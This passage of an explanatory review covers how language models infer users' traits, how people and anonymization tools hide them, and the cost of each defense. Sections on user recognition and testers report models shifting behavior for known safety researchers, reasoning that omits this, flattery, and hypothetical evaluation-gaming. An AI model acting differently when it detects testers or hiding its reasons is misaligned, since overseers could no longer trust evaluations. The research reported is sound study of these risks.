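A positive *α* pushes the activations towards "wealthy" and a negative one towards "poor", without changing the prompt. Over 120 requests, changing the activations had the same effect on the answers as stating the user's traits in the prompt. As the team gradually raised the status setting, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

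### Does the probe read the person or the words?

When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the status probe classifies the user as wealthy. Viegas asked whether such a probe captures an attribute of the user or only of the user's words. If it captures only the words, it would also classify a car-wash worker who mentions a Rolls-Royce as wealthy.

*What gives you away*, a blog post from August 2026, measured how far changes to a user's message shifted the probes' readings on a small Llama model. It used 520 pairs of messages, made by changing one feature at a time in 48 ordinary messages to a chatbot.

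| Change to the message | Effect on the probe |
|---|---|
| One emoji | Gender changed in 15% of pairs, always from male to female |
| Lowercase letters or missing punctuation | Education fell in 7% |
| Typos | Education changed in 8%, nearly always downward |
| Words such as "five-star" | Status changed in 6 of 10 pairs |
| Words such as "cheapest" | Status changed in 1 of 16 pairs |
| British spelling | Almost none |

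British spelling had almost no effect because none of the five probes measured nationality. The boiler message, with its lowercase letters and missing apostrophes, would probably lower the education reading, although a chemistry student typed it in a hurry. The blogger repeated the test on three larger models, and the changes mostly moved the probe readings in the same directions.

Some of the probe's readings look like word association. It rated "My husband and I" 97% likely to come from a man, slightly higher than "My wife and I". The probe seems to have assigned the husband's gender to the writer, though it classified the writer of "I have a husband" as female.

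The gender probe also defaulted strongly to male. It gave a neutral message a score of 2.75, or a 94% probability that the writer was male. "As a dad of three" raised the score to 5.5, or 99.6%. "As a mum of three" lowered it by the same amount, but only to zero, or 50%. Part of this default could come from the probe's training, but the model evidently has a male default too. When the blogger asked it directly for the user's gender after a neutral message, it answered "male" 78% of the time.

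### Inferring the user model from behavior

A model may act on what it has inferred about a user without stating it. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro. If the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the model gives the rate for the yen. In the first case the model has treated the user as French, though a tourist in Paris might have wanted the rate for another currency.

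Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce call this a revealed belief. To measure it, they add questions that a model can't answer well without assuming something about the user, such as where to renew a driver's license. A second model reads the answers and records what the first model assumed.

They then trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that takes in another copy's activations and answers questions about them in plain English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They trained it only on examples where the model's answers matched the trait given in the prompt. Unlike a probe, a decoder can also answer questions about traits it wasn't trained on.

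In conversations with real people, the decoder for a small Llama model got gender right 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. So the user model was often wrong about the person but still predicted how the chatbot would behave. Accuracy was much higher on Reddit, probably because people reveal much more there than in a short chat.

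Asking directly worked even worse on the larger Llama model. It gave the right gender at most 26% of the time, while the decoder was right 47% of the time. Models may avoid stating a user's gender because developers have trained them to be cautious about the subject.

The result also depends on the question asked. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whereas the blogger's probe on another Llama model defaulted to male. A model may therefore not represent its user in one consistent way, and a single test question can be misleading. Transluce's later and more general tool, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), can also reveal user attributes and other hidden information, such as secret hints.

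### Books, holidays and salaries

Steering a small model can produce crude stereotypes. When the same blogger steered three small models towards a higher-status user, the salaries they recommended rose by 141%. Companies train their most advanced models much more carefully in how to treat users, so in August 2026 the blogger also tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.

One test used two invented people who never stated their class. One talked about Aspen and boarding school, and the other about double shifts and a flat that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini advised the first to ask for about $147,500 and the second about $145,000, a difference of less than 2%, but later estimated that the first earned $800,000 to $1 million and the second about $85,000. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but listed the clues.

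For book requests, however, the model recommended more romance and romantic comedies when the message was cheerful and had a smiling emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. When asked, the model said that the cheerful writer was probably a woman. Travelers who sounded feminine got more advice about safety and wellness, while those who sounded masculine got more suggestions for surfing and nightlife.

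The blogger guesses that training has left the stereotypes in place but taught models not to use them where that would look like discrimination. The salary results fit this explanation, but the book results have a simpler one, since a cheerful tone may suggest a taste for cheerful books whatever the reader's gender. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to steer the gender representation while leaving the emoji in the message. The blogger did this once, on a small model, with a question about staying calm during turbulence. An emoji made the answer more reassuring, and steering the model back towards "male" removed the change, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

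### Dialect, education and first language

If a model gives two groups of people different answers, it may have inferred who they are and adapted, copied the style of their requests, or understood some requests less well. Most studies measure the difference without separating these causes.

Most evidence on how models respond to a user's education comes from studies in which the user states it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, describe a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama model gave fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English, and were more often condescending. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that Llama 3.3's accuracy on the same question also varied with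 the user's identity. The model's internal representation of the facts stayed intact, so the identity affected which answer it gave rather than what it had learned.

Haq and Saldías tested whether dialect has the same effect as a stated identity. They gave two open-weight models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a short response. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man. In others the user stated no identity, and only the instruction was written in African American English or Singapore English.

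Stating a Black identity made the models refuse more often. Writing in dialect reduced refusals almost to zero and brought the responses slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, but it also made them more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías think safety training makes models respond to explicit words such as "Black" but not to dialect. That is plausible, but the dialect prompts were artificial. One began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which a model might have treated as a casual request.

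*Lost in Simulation* (2026) had real people use AI agents to complete tasks and found that the agents succeeded less often for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. The results don't show whether the agents inferred anything about these users or just understood them less well.

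#### Less fluent English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. They rated the English from 1 to 4 on content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

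For the aspects of fluency that mattered, each extra point was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Using a model ten times as large added about 0.21 points. If each point of fluency has the same effect, going from the lowest to the highest level on the most important aspect would add 0.42 points, as much as making the model 100 times larger.

The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they did copy poor organization and a limited vocabulary. Someone who uses a chatbot to make up for weak English may therefore get weaker writing back. Copying the style or misunderstanding the request could each cause this, even if the model infers nothing about the person's first language. The size of the effect is uncertain because a model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of human judges.

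Models can also fail to adapt when adapting would help. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) studied people who mix two languages, such as Korean and English, in one request. The models picked up rough clues about which language a user spoke better, but used almost the same mix of languages for people with limited skills as for native speakers.

### Users the model recognizes by name

User awareness is a model's capacity to infer who its user is and to act on that inference. Zhong and colleagues tested it with 280 identities in four groups of 70:

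- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the first group
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the general public

Claude received each identity through an email address and a memory file in Claude Code. It then did four tasks unrelated to the user, each with about 100 questions. The table shows how its behavior differed between the well-known AI people and the general public.

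| Task | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Choose an action in an ethical dilemma and predict whether it would really act that way | 1.4 percentage points less confident |
| Estimate its chance of solving a very hard exam question | 1.5 percentage points less confident |
| Grade an AI's answer out of 10 | 0.11 points lower |
| Respond to a request that might be harmful | About as many refusals, but it reasoned first in 10 percentage points more of the trials |

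The average differences are too small for a user to notice. For example, if a model's stated confidence was 80% for an ordinary person, it would be 78.6% for a well-known AI researcher. Statistical tests rule out chance as an explanation for the average differences, but the differences are much larger for a few people.

The largest shifts were for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With Askell as the user, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5 percentage points, far outside the variation among ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, but 14 points more likely to do so when the user was the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but accounted for eight of the ten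 largest overall shifts. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment, and think training produced the effect by accident.

#### Fame, employer or name?

The celebrities hardly changed Claude's confidence in its own behavior, so fame alone doesn't explain the shifts. The employer explains part of them, since invented people at the same organizations shifted Claude's confidence in the same direction as the real ones, but by less. The rest must come from what the model has learned about particular people.

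Zhong and colleagues then tested 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary users. With Askell as the user, 22 of the models were less confident in their own behavior, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. At least 21 gave lower grades in each of two versions of the grading task. None shifted significantly in the opposite direction.

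The identities that produce the largest shifts differ between models. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift of the 280 identities tested, and Askell came 45th. An invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, a safety organization, came second, so an employer can sometimes have more effect than a famous name.

#### What the written reasoning leaves out

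Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad behavior. Older models often mentioned the user in this reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of the cross-model trials with Askell, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest GPT and Claude models tested did so in less than 3%, though their behavior still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

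For Claude and GPT, researchers may see only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out mentions of the user. But the written reasoning can't be the main cause of the shifts, because Claude kept 80% to 83% of its average drop in confidence with well-known AI people when reasoning was turned off. By contrast, stating that an invented user tested Claude for misbehavior lowered its confidence by 3.8 percentage points with reasoning on, but only 1.7 with reasoning off.

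Identity probably matters less in general than it did in these four tasks. Zhong and colleagues chose them after a pilot and dropped several others that had shown no effect, most of which had clear-cut answers. They also measured mainly what Claude said about itself and how it graded, not how well it did a user's work.

### One inference, four uses

The same inference that lets a model explain something at the right level could also let it flatter or manipulate a user, or behave better when the user is testing it. The evidence for these four uses varies widely.

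#### Helpful tailoring

*Language Models Model Us* points out that a model should explain gravity differently to an eight-year-old and a physics graduate. The euro answer shows that models tailor replies to what they infer, and a test between AI models shows that tailoring can help. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model explained math problems to another. When the explainer was told which model it was helping, the accuracy of weaker models rose by up to 10%, while strong ones hardly benefited. The explainer didn't have to infer the other model's identity, so the test shows only the benefit of knowing the audience.

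#### Flattery

A model can also flatter people because it misjudges what they want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe what users were looking for. One set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and included only posts by people who had behaved badly. The phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27% of Gemini's.

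The team trained probes on these assumptions, and using the probes to steer the models reduced the flattery, which is evidence that the assumptions help cause it. But pushing a model towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made it flatter more, so the link isn't simple. Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person asked the same question. They suggest that models flatter because they learned from conversations between people, which is plausible but harder to test.

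Models may also adapt to a user's opinions without saying so in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county should vote on resettling refugees, accompanied by signs of the user's politics or values. Among answers that sided with the user, all 15 models mentioned the tailoring less often in their reasoning when they had to infer the preference from material such as emails than when a summary stated it. They also mentioned it less often when the information came from a tool, as when an agent searches someone's inbox.

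#### Persuasion

*Language Models Model Us* compares a future AI with hidden aims to a con artist, who must keep a victim's trust for a long time and avoid claims the victim won't believe. A good model of the user would help the AI do both. The article's experiment measured only how well a language model guesses traits, so this remains an argument about what such an AI could do.

Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (2026) studied influence on 992 people who asked a model for advice every day for five days. Some used a plain model, and others used one personalized with their earlier chats or a survey they had filled in. Most changes in how people related to the model came from repeated use, whether or not it was personalized, but personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. That effect matters for privacy because a model can infer more about people who share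 more, but it doesn't show that a model can use an inferred trait to change someone's mind.

#### Recognizing a tester

*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* raises the possibility that a model infers it is being tested by OpenAI and pretends to be nice until the test is over. Researchers have shown parts of this behavior. Choi, Li and colleagues found that a model tailors its answers to a judge when told which model is judging. Zhong and colleagues found that some descriptions of a user as a tester led Claude to mention that it might be under evaluation in up to 48% of its responses.

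Neither result shows a model hiding bad behavior from a tester it has recognized. With well-known researchers, Claude mostly became more hesitant and graded more harshly, which is strange but not obviously deceptive. Zhong and colleagues worry that a future model that can recognize users in the same way could behave well for most of them and manipulate a powerful few.

### Why invented users can mislead

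Safety tests usually use made-up names and companies. If a behavior depends on what a model has learned about a real person, an invented user can't trigger it. Adding a few real people may not be enough. If a developer tests 1,000 users and five of them each shift the model's confidence by five percentage points, the average moves by only 0.025 points, so the developer has to check the results person by person. The developer also has to repeat this for every model, because the people who affected Claude most were not the ones who affected GLM-5.2 most.

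Safety researchers who test a model from their own accounts may see different behavior from what the public sees, because Claude behaved more unusually with them than with any other users. They can check for this by running the same prompts under an ordinary name or with no identity in the context.

Invented users, like the SynthPAI characters, can make a model seem better at reading people than it is. *Lost in Simulation* found that users simulated by a language model are unreliable stand-ins for people even when the test only measures whether an agent completes its task.

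## Can people tell what they reveal, and hold it back?

Someone who doesn't want a chatbot to guess their age or income can try to keep the clues out of their messages. To succeed, they have to recognize the clues, remove them, and still leave enough detail to get a useful answer. Experiments suggest that people are poor at both recognizing and removing the clues. How much worse the answer gets without them depends on the question.

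### Spotting the clue

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested 240 American adults on 32 comments from SynthPAI, the collection of invented Reddit-style comments. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) Each comment revealed one of eight traits. Participants read four comments and rated how likely a language model was to infer each trait.

Participants rated the right trait as "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. Wang and colleagues put chance at 40%, because two of the five possible answers counted as correct. But a person who guessed at random and never chose the neutral middle answer would score 50%, so the 48% is little evidence of skill. On a second score, which also gave credit for ruling out the other seven traits, participants averaged 0.58, while the same guesser would average 0.50.

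Participants spotted location most often (67%) and occupation least often (21%). In one example, a model inferred that a writer was a taxi driver from their remark that people respected them more for "driving them around". Frequent chatbot users did no better than occasional ones, and age and education made no detectable difference. Participants also raised many false alarms, and someone who suspects every detail will delete harmless ones that could have improved the model's answer.

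### Removing the clue

The researchers then told participants which trait each comment revealed and asked them to hide it without changing the meaning. Only 28% of the rewritten comments kept a language model from inferring the trait. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded with 50%.

Wang and colleagues also tried Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in a message and replaces them with placeholders or vaguer words. It found such details in only 78% of the comments. Placeholders hid the trait in 24% of those comments, and vaguer words hid it in 12%. Rescriber's developers designed it to remove stated details such as names, so it was likely to miss subtler clues.

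To find out what worked, the researchers classified 124 of the participants' rewrites. Some combined several strategies.

| Strategy | Rewrites using it | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or replacing phrases while keeping the facts | 74 | 36% |
| Deleting the clue | 41 | 63% |
| Replacing it with something more general | 24 | 67% |
| Making the statement ambiguous | 14 | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% |

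These success rates are too high because the researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures. Adjusting roughly for the overall success rate of 28% gives about 18% for rewording and 35% to 49% for the other four strategies. The groups are too small to rank those four, but rewording was clearly the worst, even though people used it most.

Rewording often fails because it leaves revealing details in the text. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and a model could still infer Munich. A participant hid the location by replacing the palace with a local ghost story spot and the monarch with a man, and by dropping the word "ornate".

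Some successful rewrites lost much of the original meaning. A 23-year-old's complaint that every hidden spot downtown was already on Instagram became "People on social media know a lot of places," which hides the writer's age but also removes the complaint. The study's automatic similarity score was above 0.8 out of 1 even for the most heavily altered rewrites, so it doesn't seem to capture this kind of loss.

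Real users have a harder task in one way, because nobody tells them which trait they are about to reveal. But they know their own lives, and they have more reason to be careful than people editing a stranger's invented comments.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

A careful user can still give information away by answering a chatbot's questions. Whoever sets up the chatbot can give it hidden instructions to find out, for example, where users live. After each reply, the chatbot updates its guess and asks a question to narrow it further. No single answer has to reveal much. If a user could live in any of 1,000 towns and each answer rules out three quarters of those remaining, five answers leave about one.

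Questions meant to draw out personal information are hard to recognize because a good adviser would ask many of them too. *The Severance Problem* (2026) proposes a checklist of personal circumstances that an assistant should consider before giving advice and warns that someone could use the same list to collect more personal information.

When Staab and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 act this out, the questioner correctly inferred location 60% of the time, age 50% and sex 68%. The 68% for sex is only moderately better than guessing, but the 60% for location is impressive because there are so many possible answers. A model playing a character may be better or worse than a person at hiding information, so later researchers tested people.

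In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to ordinary chatbots or to ones instructed to collect personal data. More than 90% of those who talked to a data-seeking chatbot disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of people who received a voluntary form.

The more direct chatbots collected the most data, but people trusted them less and often lied to them. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, of whom 33 had talked to a direct chatbot and only four to the empathetic one. The empathetic chatbot collected less data than the direct ones but much more than an ordinary chatbot, and people trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. People can therefore protect themselves when they notice that a chatbot is collecting their data, but a friendly manner makes this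 harder to notice.

In *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 84 people in China, mostly young adults, used chatbots for help with study, work and everyday life. Each chatbot in the main test had a hidden goal of obtaining one type of information, such as finances or health. Chatbots that used persuasion strategies obtained some of this information in 62% of conversations, compared with 20% for chatbots with the same goal but no such strategies. The paper also reports 33% for the second group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Participants did not detect the manipulation. They said afterwards that the information they gave was genuine, but the researchers did not check it.

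Both trials used paid volunteers, who may have felt safer with a study's chatbot than they would with an unknown app. Neither trial is evidence that a major chat service questions its users this way.

### What each removed clue costs

The next example is an illustration. The message is invented, and the costs are estimates rather than experimental results.

> im 5 months pregnant and since i told my boss at the garage hes cut my shifts from 5 to 2. its a wee place in Dundee so everyone will know if i complain. what can i do?

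Each row of the table changes one kind of clue and leaves the others in place.

| Change | What it hides | Cost to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Dundee" becomes "Britain" | The town | Very low: the same basic protections apply across Britain, though the model can't suggest a local advice center |
| She leaves out the pregnancy | The pregnancy and probably her sex | High: British law forbids employers to treat a worker worse because she is pregnant, and the answer would miss this |
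| She uses standard spelling and writes "small" for "wee" | Most of the clues in her style | None, and the answer may improve slightly, since models tend to respond better to fluent English |
| She asks a general question about pregnant workers' shifts | Her own situation, to some extent | Moderate: she gets the law but no advice on complaining in a small workplace |

Even the general question suggests that the writer or someone close to her is pregnant. She could hide the topic completely only by not asking about it.

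The town and the garage add little to the advice, but together with the pregnancy they might identify one woman. If she leaves out the town and the garage, the message could have come from any of thousands of people. Hiding who she is from the model would therefore weaken the advice much less than hiding what is happening to her. If the account is in her own name, the company running the service still knows who she is.

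In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) found that many real requests contain details the answer doesn't need. They took requests rich in personal details and searched for the most private version of each that still got an acceptable answer. With GPT-5, they could delete 86% of the details and make another 9% more general, leaving 6% that had to stay unchanged. With the smallest model they tested, 70% had to stay unchanged. Users can't rely on the model to tell them what to leave out, though, because models asked to predict which details were necessary usually kept too much.

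*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that withholding personal information can make advice less safe for the people who most need it. The researchers asked three leading models for health and financial advice without describing the user. A model acting as judge rated the answers 5 out of 7 for safety when it had no information about the user, but only 3 when it considered the circumstances of a highly vulnerable person, such as someone with a low income, debts and a chronic illness. Including five facts about the person in the request closed only part of this gap, raising the rating to almost 4. No human experts checked the ratings.

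The two studies are compatible because they judged answers by different standards. Zhou and colleagues checked whether an edited request got as good an answer as the original. If the original never mentioned the user's debts, their test couldn't detect that the answer failed to consider those debts. Kempermann and colleagues judged the advice against the person's whole situation. Together, the results support leaving out names, employers and exact places but keeping the circumstances the advice depends on.

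### Which inferences people want to control

Many people don't mind a chatbot drawing conclusions about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers things about users from their ChatGPT histories. Eighteen people rated how comfortable they were with a total of 215 inferences about themselves, about half of which the tool had selected for being sensitive. The average rating was 4 out of 5, and participants were generally more curious than upset.

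Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that people found intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. When the tool suggested that one woman might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She had not realized that her chats could reveal this, so she could not have decided to hold it back. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) similarly found that showing people what a model had inferred from their phone data changed how willing they said they were to share that data.

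Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company would use it to improve its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict the use of accurate ones, let temporary ones expire, and approve each outside recipient.

Leaving out personal facts would not have prevented some of the errors. One user had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that user. Monteiro and colleagues argue that people can't fully control what a model infers by limiting what they type, because a detail they need for one task can also support a conclusion they don't want drawn. The woman in Dundee, for example, must mention her pregnancy to get the right advice but may not want an advertiser to learn of it.

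Most of the 18 participants were daily users who were very familiar with AI, and they had agreed to put their chat histories through the tool, so they may be less concerned than most people about what models infer. The tool shows what a model could infer from their chats, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers or stores.

### Can withholding be meaningful?

The case for yes is that users can avoid stating facts about themselves, use separate accounts for work and health, and turn memory off. These steps keep a model from combining years of evidence, and models infer much less from a single conversation. Withholding also doesn't have to be perfect, because a curious employer can't confidently act on a message that could have come from thousands of people.

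These choices are less effective against the company running the service, which may be able to link separate accounts through a shared device or payment card. They also depend on users understanding the settings. In a British survey by Malki and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, few people used chatbots' privacy controls, and many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do.

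Some of the evidence is beyond users' control, which is a reason to doubt that they can hold back what they reveal. People can delete old posts and keep new ones out of training, but neither step removes what an existing model has learned about their writing. So a well-known blogger who carefully avoids personal facts may still be recognizable from a new text.

Other people can also expose a careful user. Participants in Zhan and colleagues' trial revealed details about friends and family members, who had no say in it. And if friends share writing habits, as Piper suspects, even someone who has published nothing may write in a way that points to their friends.

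Hiding a trait doesn't guarantee neutral treatment either. Many models default to treating a user as male when they have little evidence of gender, so a woman who hides hers may get answers meant for a man. To avoid this, she would have to disclose her gender or ask the model not to assume one.

Withholding a fact is therefore most useful when the answer doesn't require it and the recipient can't get it elsewhere. The woman in Dundee can keep the name of her town from the model and lose almost nothing. But people can only choose to withhold a detail if they realize what it reveals, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't. Typing a clue is therefore weak evidence that someone agreed to share what a model can infer from it.

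## Which technical defenses work, and what do they cost?

Software can look for clues to a writer's traits that the writer has overlooked, and remove or disguise them before anyone else reads the text. To test such a defense, researchers have a strong model infer the writer's traits before and after the change, then score how much of the meaning is left. They need both measurements because deleting every word would hide the traits but leave no meaning.

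### Redacting names and places

Redaction software blanks out items in fixed categories, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and leaves everything else, including slang, spelling and the situation the writer describes. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Reddit user who walked over after final exams to see the "left shark" live. The comment contains no place name for the software to remove, but a model can infer where the writer lived because the "left shark" was a dancer in a shark costume at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona.

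Deleting only some of the clues may achieve nothing. In another of their examples, the writer was nine when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. If the software deletes the "25", anyone who knows that the iPhone came out in 2007 can still work out the writer's age.

On 426 real Reddit profiles, Microsoft's Azure redaction tool reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 86.7% to 66.3%. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) tested the tool on 723 invented comments, and another model's accuracy fell only from 62% to 61%. Zaman and Garimella note that companies also share chat logs with researchers and prepare them for advertising, usually after removing names and other identifiers. But a model could still infer the countries of most people who donated their chat histories, even after Zaman and Garimella removed the donors' descriptions of themselves.

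Redaction also makes casual writing hard to read. When Staab and colleagues showed people 100 texts that Azure had redacted, most raters considered only 37% of them usable in an online conversation. The method suits court documents and patient records better, because readers can be sure that the software has only deleted words, not changed them.

### Polishing a text with a chatbot

Many people already have a chatbot polish their writing, which changes the style throughout. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much this hides about the writer. They had three older models, including GPT-3.5, polish texts by people whose traits they knew, then tried to predict those traits from the polished texts with classifiers trained on the originals. The table gives average F1 scores.

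| Trait | Original text | Polished text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Political party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Polishing removed most of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing for age, but only about two fifths of it for the other traits. Swearing, for example, still correlated with openness and conscientiousness after polishing, but the use of long words no longer correlated with openness.

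The protection may be weaker than these scores suggest. An attacker could train a classifier on polished texts, and it might learn to use the remaining clues. A modern language model might also do better than the study's simple classifiers, especially since polishing keeps the content. On a scale where 1 is identical in meaning, 87% of the polished texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the originals.

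#### Whose style disappears?

Polishing also made people's writing more alike. Where the change was statistically significant, variation in the texts' complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and type of text. Sourati and colleagues found a similar decline in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts published after ChatGPT's release. That evidence is weaker, because the decline in the abstracts began before the release and AI use did not predict the change in the news articles.

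When classifying the polished texts, the classifiers more often mistook young writers for older ones, women for men and Republicans for Democrats than the reverse. A young woman who polishes her writing may hide her age and gender by sounding more like an older man. Language-based assessments in mental healthcare and recruitment, which rely on differences in style, could also become less reliable, according to Nature Asia (2026).

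### Guess, explain, rewrite, guess again

Polishing a text changes harmless words as readily as revealing ones. Adversarial anonymization targets the revealing ones. One model, the attacker, infers personal details from the text, and another, the editor, rewrites the words that reveal them. Both can be copies of the same model.

1. The attacker guesses the writer's traits and explains which parts of the text led to each guess.
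2. The editor rewrites those parts, usually by making them more general, and leaves the rest alone.
3. The attacker reads only the new version and guesses again. The loop ends when it can no longer infer the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

*AgentStealth* (2025) describes a text whose author mentions "travelling with my husband", and the attacker infers that the author is married. The editor changes "husband" to "partner", but the attacker still infers a relationship. In the next round, the editor removes subtler signs, such as possessive phrases and references to shared pleasures, and the attacker finds no direct evidence.

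Staab and colleagues tested the loop on the Reddit profiles they had used for Azure. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. GPT-4 achieved less in five rounds of rewriting without the attacker's explanations than in two rounds with them.

The loop is best at hiding exact facts. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city for only 1.3% of the writers whose city was known, compared with 24.6% after redaction by Azure. But it still named the right country in 46% of such cases. Some of the remaining correct guesses came from the topic alone. In a text about shades of lipstick, the editor removed every mention of the writer's sex, and the attacker still guessed correctly that she was a woman. It would presumably have guessed the same about a man who wrote about lipstick, so it was relying more on who usually writes about the topic than on information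 leaked about this writer.

#### What happens to the text

In the study of text quality, most raters considered 93% of GPT-4's rewrites usable, compared with 37% of redacted texts. They also rated the rewrites higher for meaning. Each round cost less than $0.035 per comment.

Still, every round of rewriting removes some of the content. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comment by a James Bond fan who used to imagine himself, "a bloke in Montreal", in Sean Connery's roles. The rewritten comment describes "a person in a city" who enjoys "timeless movies". The attacker now wrongly guesses that the writer is a woman, but readers can no longer tell that the comment is about Bond, so it would be useless in a conversation about Bond films.

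Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's test on invented comments allows a comparison of several methods. Meaning is a model's score from 0 to 1.

| Method | Traits inferred correctly | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 1.00 |
| Azure redaction | 61% | 0.94 |
| Dipper, a paraphrasing program | 54% | 0.85 |
| The loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 0.75 |
| The loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 |
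| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private round | 20% | 0.42 |

Each gain in privacy comes with some loss of meaning. Protection also varies by trait, which the averages don't show. GRASP's most private version reduced accuracy in guessing age from 76% to 30%, but barely changed it for income (56% to 54%). Income has only a few possible levels, so a model can often guess the right one with little evidence.

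#### Running the loop on the user's own device

To use the loop with GPT-4 or Gemini, a person must send the unprotected text to the company that runs the model. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a privacy paradox. A small model on the person's own computer avoids the problem, but small models edit poorly. When Duan and colleagues ran the loop with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the meaning score fell to 3.5 out of 10.

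The small attacker often flagged clues that were not there, so the editor rewrote harmless passages. Duan and colleagues added an arbitrator that checks each flagged clue and rejects the weak ones. The meaning score rose to 7.1, while the share of traits that a much stronger model could infer rose only from 19% to 21%. In blind comparisons, people preferred the arbitrator's version 88% of the time and the plain loop's version 4% of the time.

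Another solution is to train the small model to anonymize text. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) introduced SEAL, which trains the small model on recorded rounds of the loop run by larger models. GRASP starts with the same recordings, then has the small model write eight versions of each text and rewards those that hide the most personal information while staying readable.

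When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded the model during training for making the attacker guess wrong, it learned to disguise the clues in the text just enough to fool that attacker. A stronger attacker could still use them. They therefore changed the reward to penalize every confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong, which pushed the model to delete the clues. Any defense of this kind could leave disguised clues behind, so a text that is safe from today's attacker may not be safe from next year's, and anyone who saved it can try again.

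It is unclear which local method is best. GRASP beat SEAL in tests by GRASP's developers, and the arbitrator beat SEAL in tests by Duan and colleagues, but nobody has compared GRASP with the arbitrator. All these tests also used models to score most of the results.

### A guarantee against every attacker

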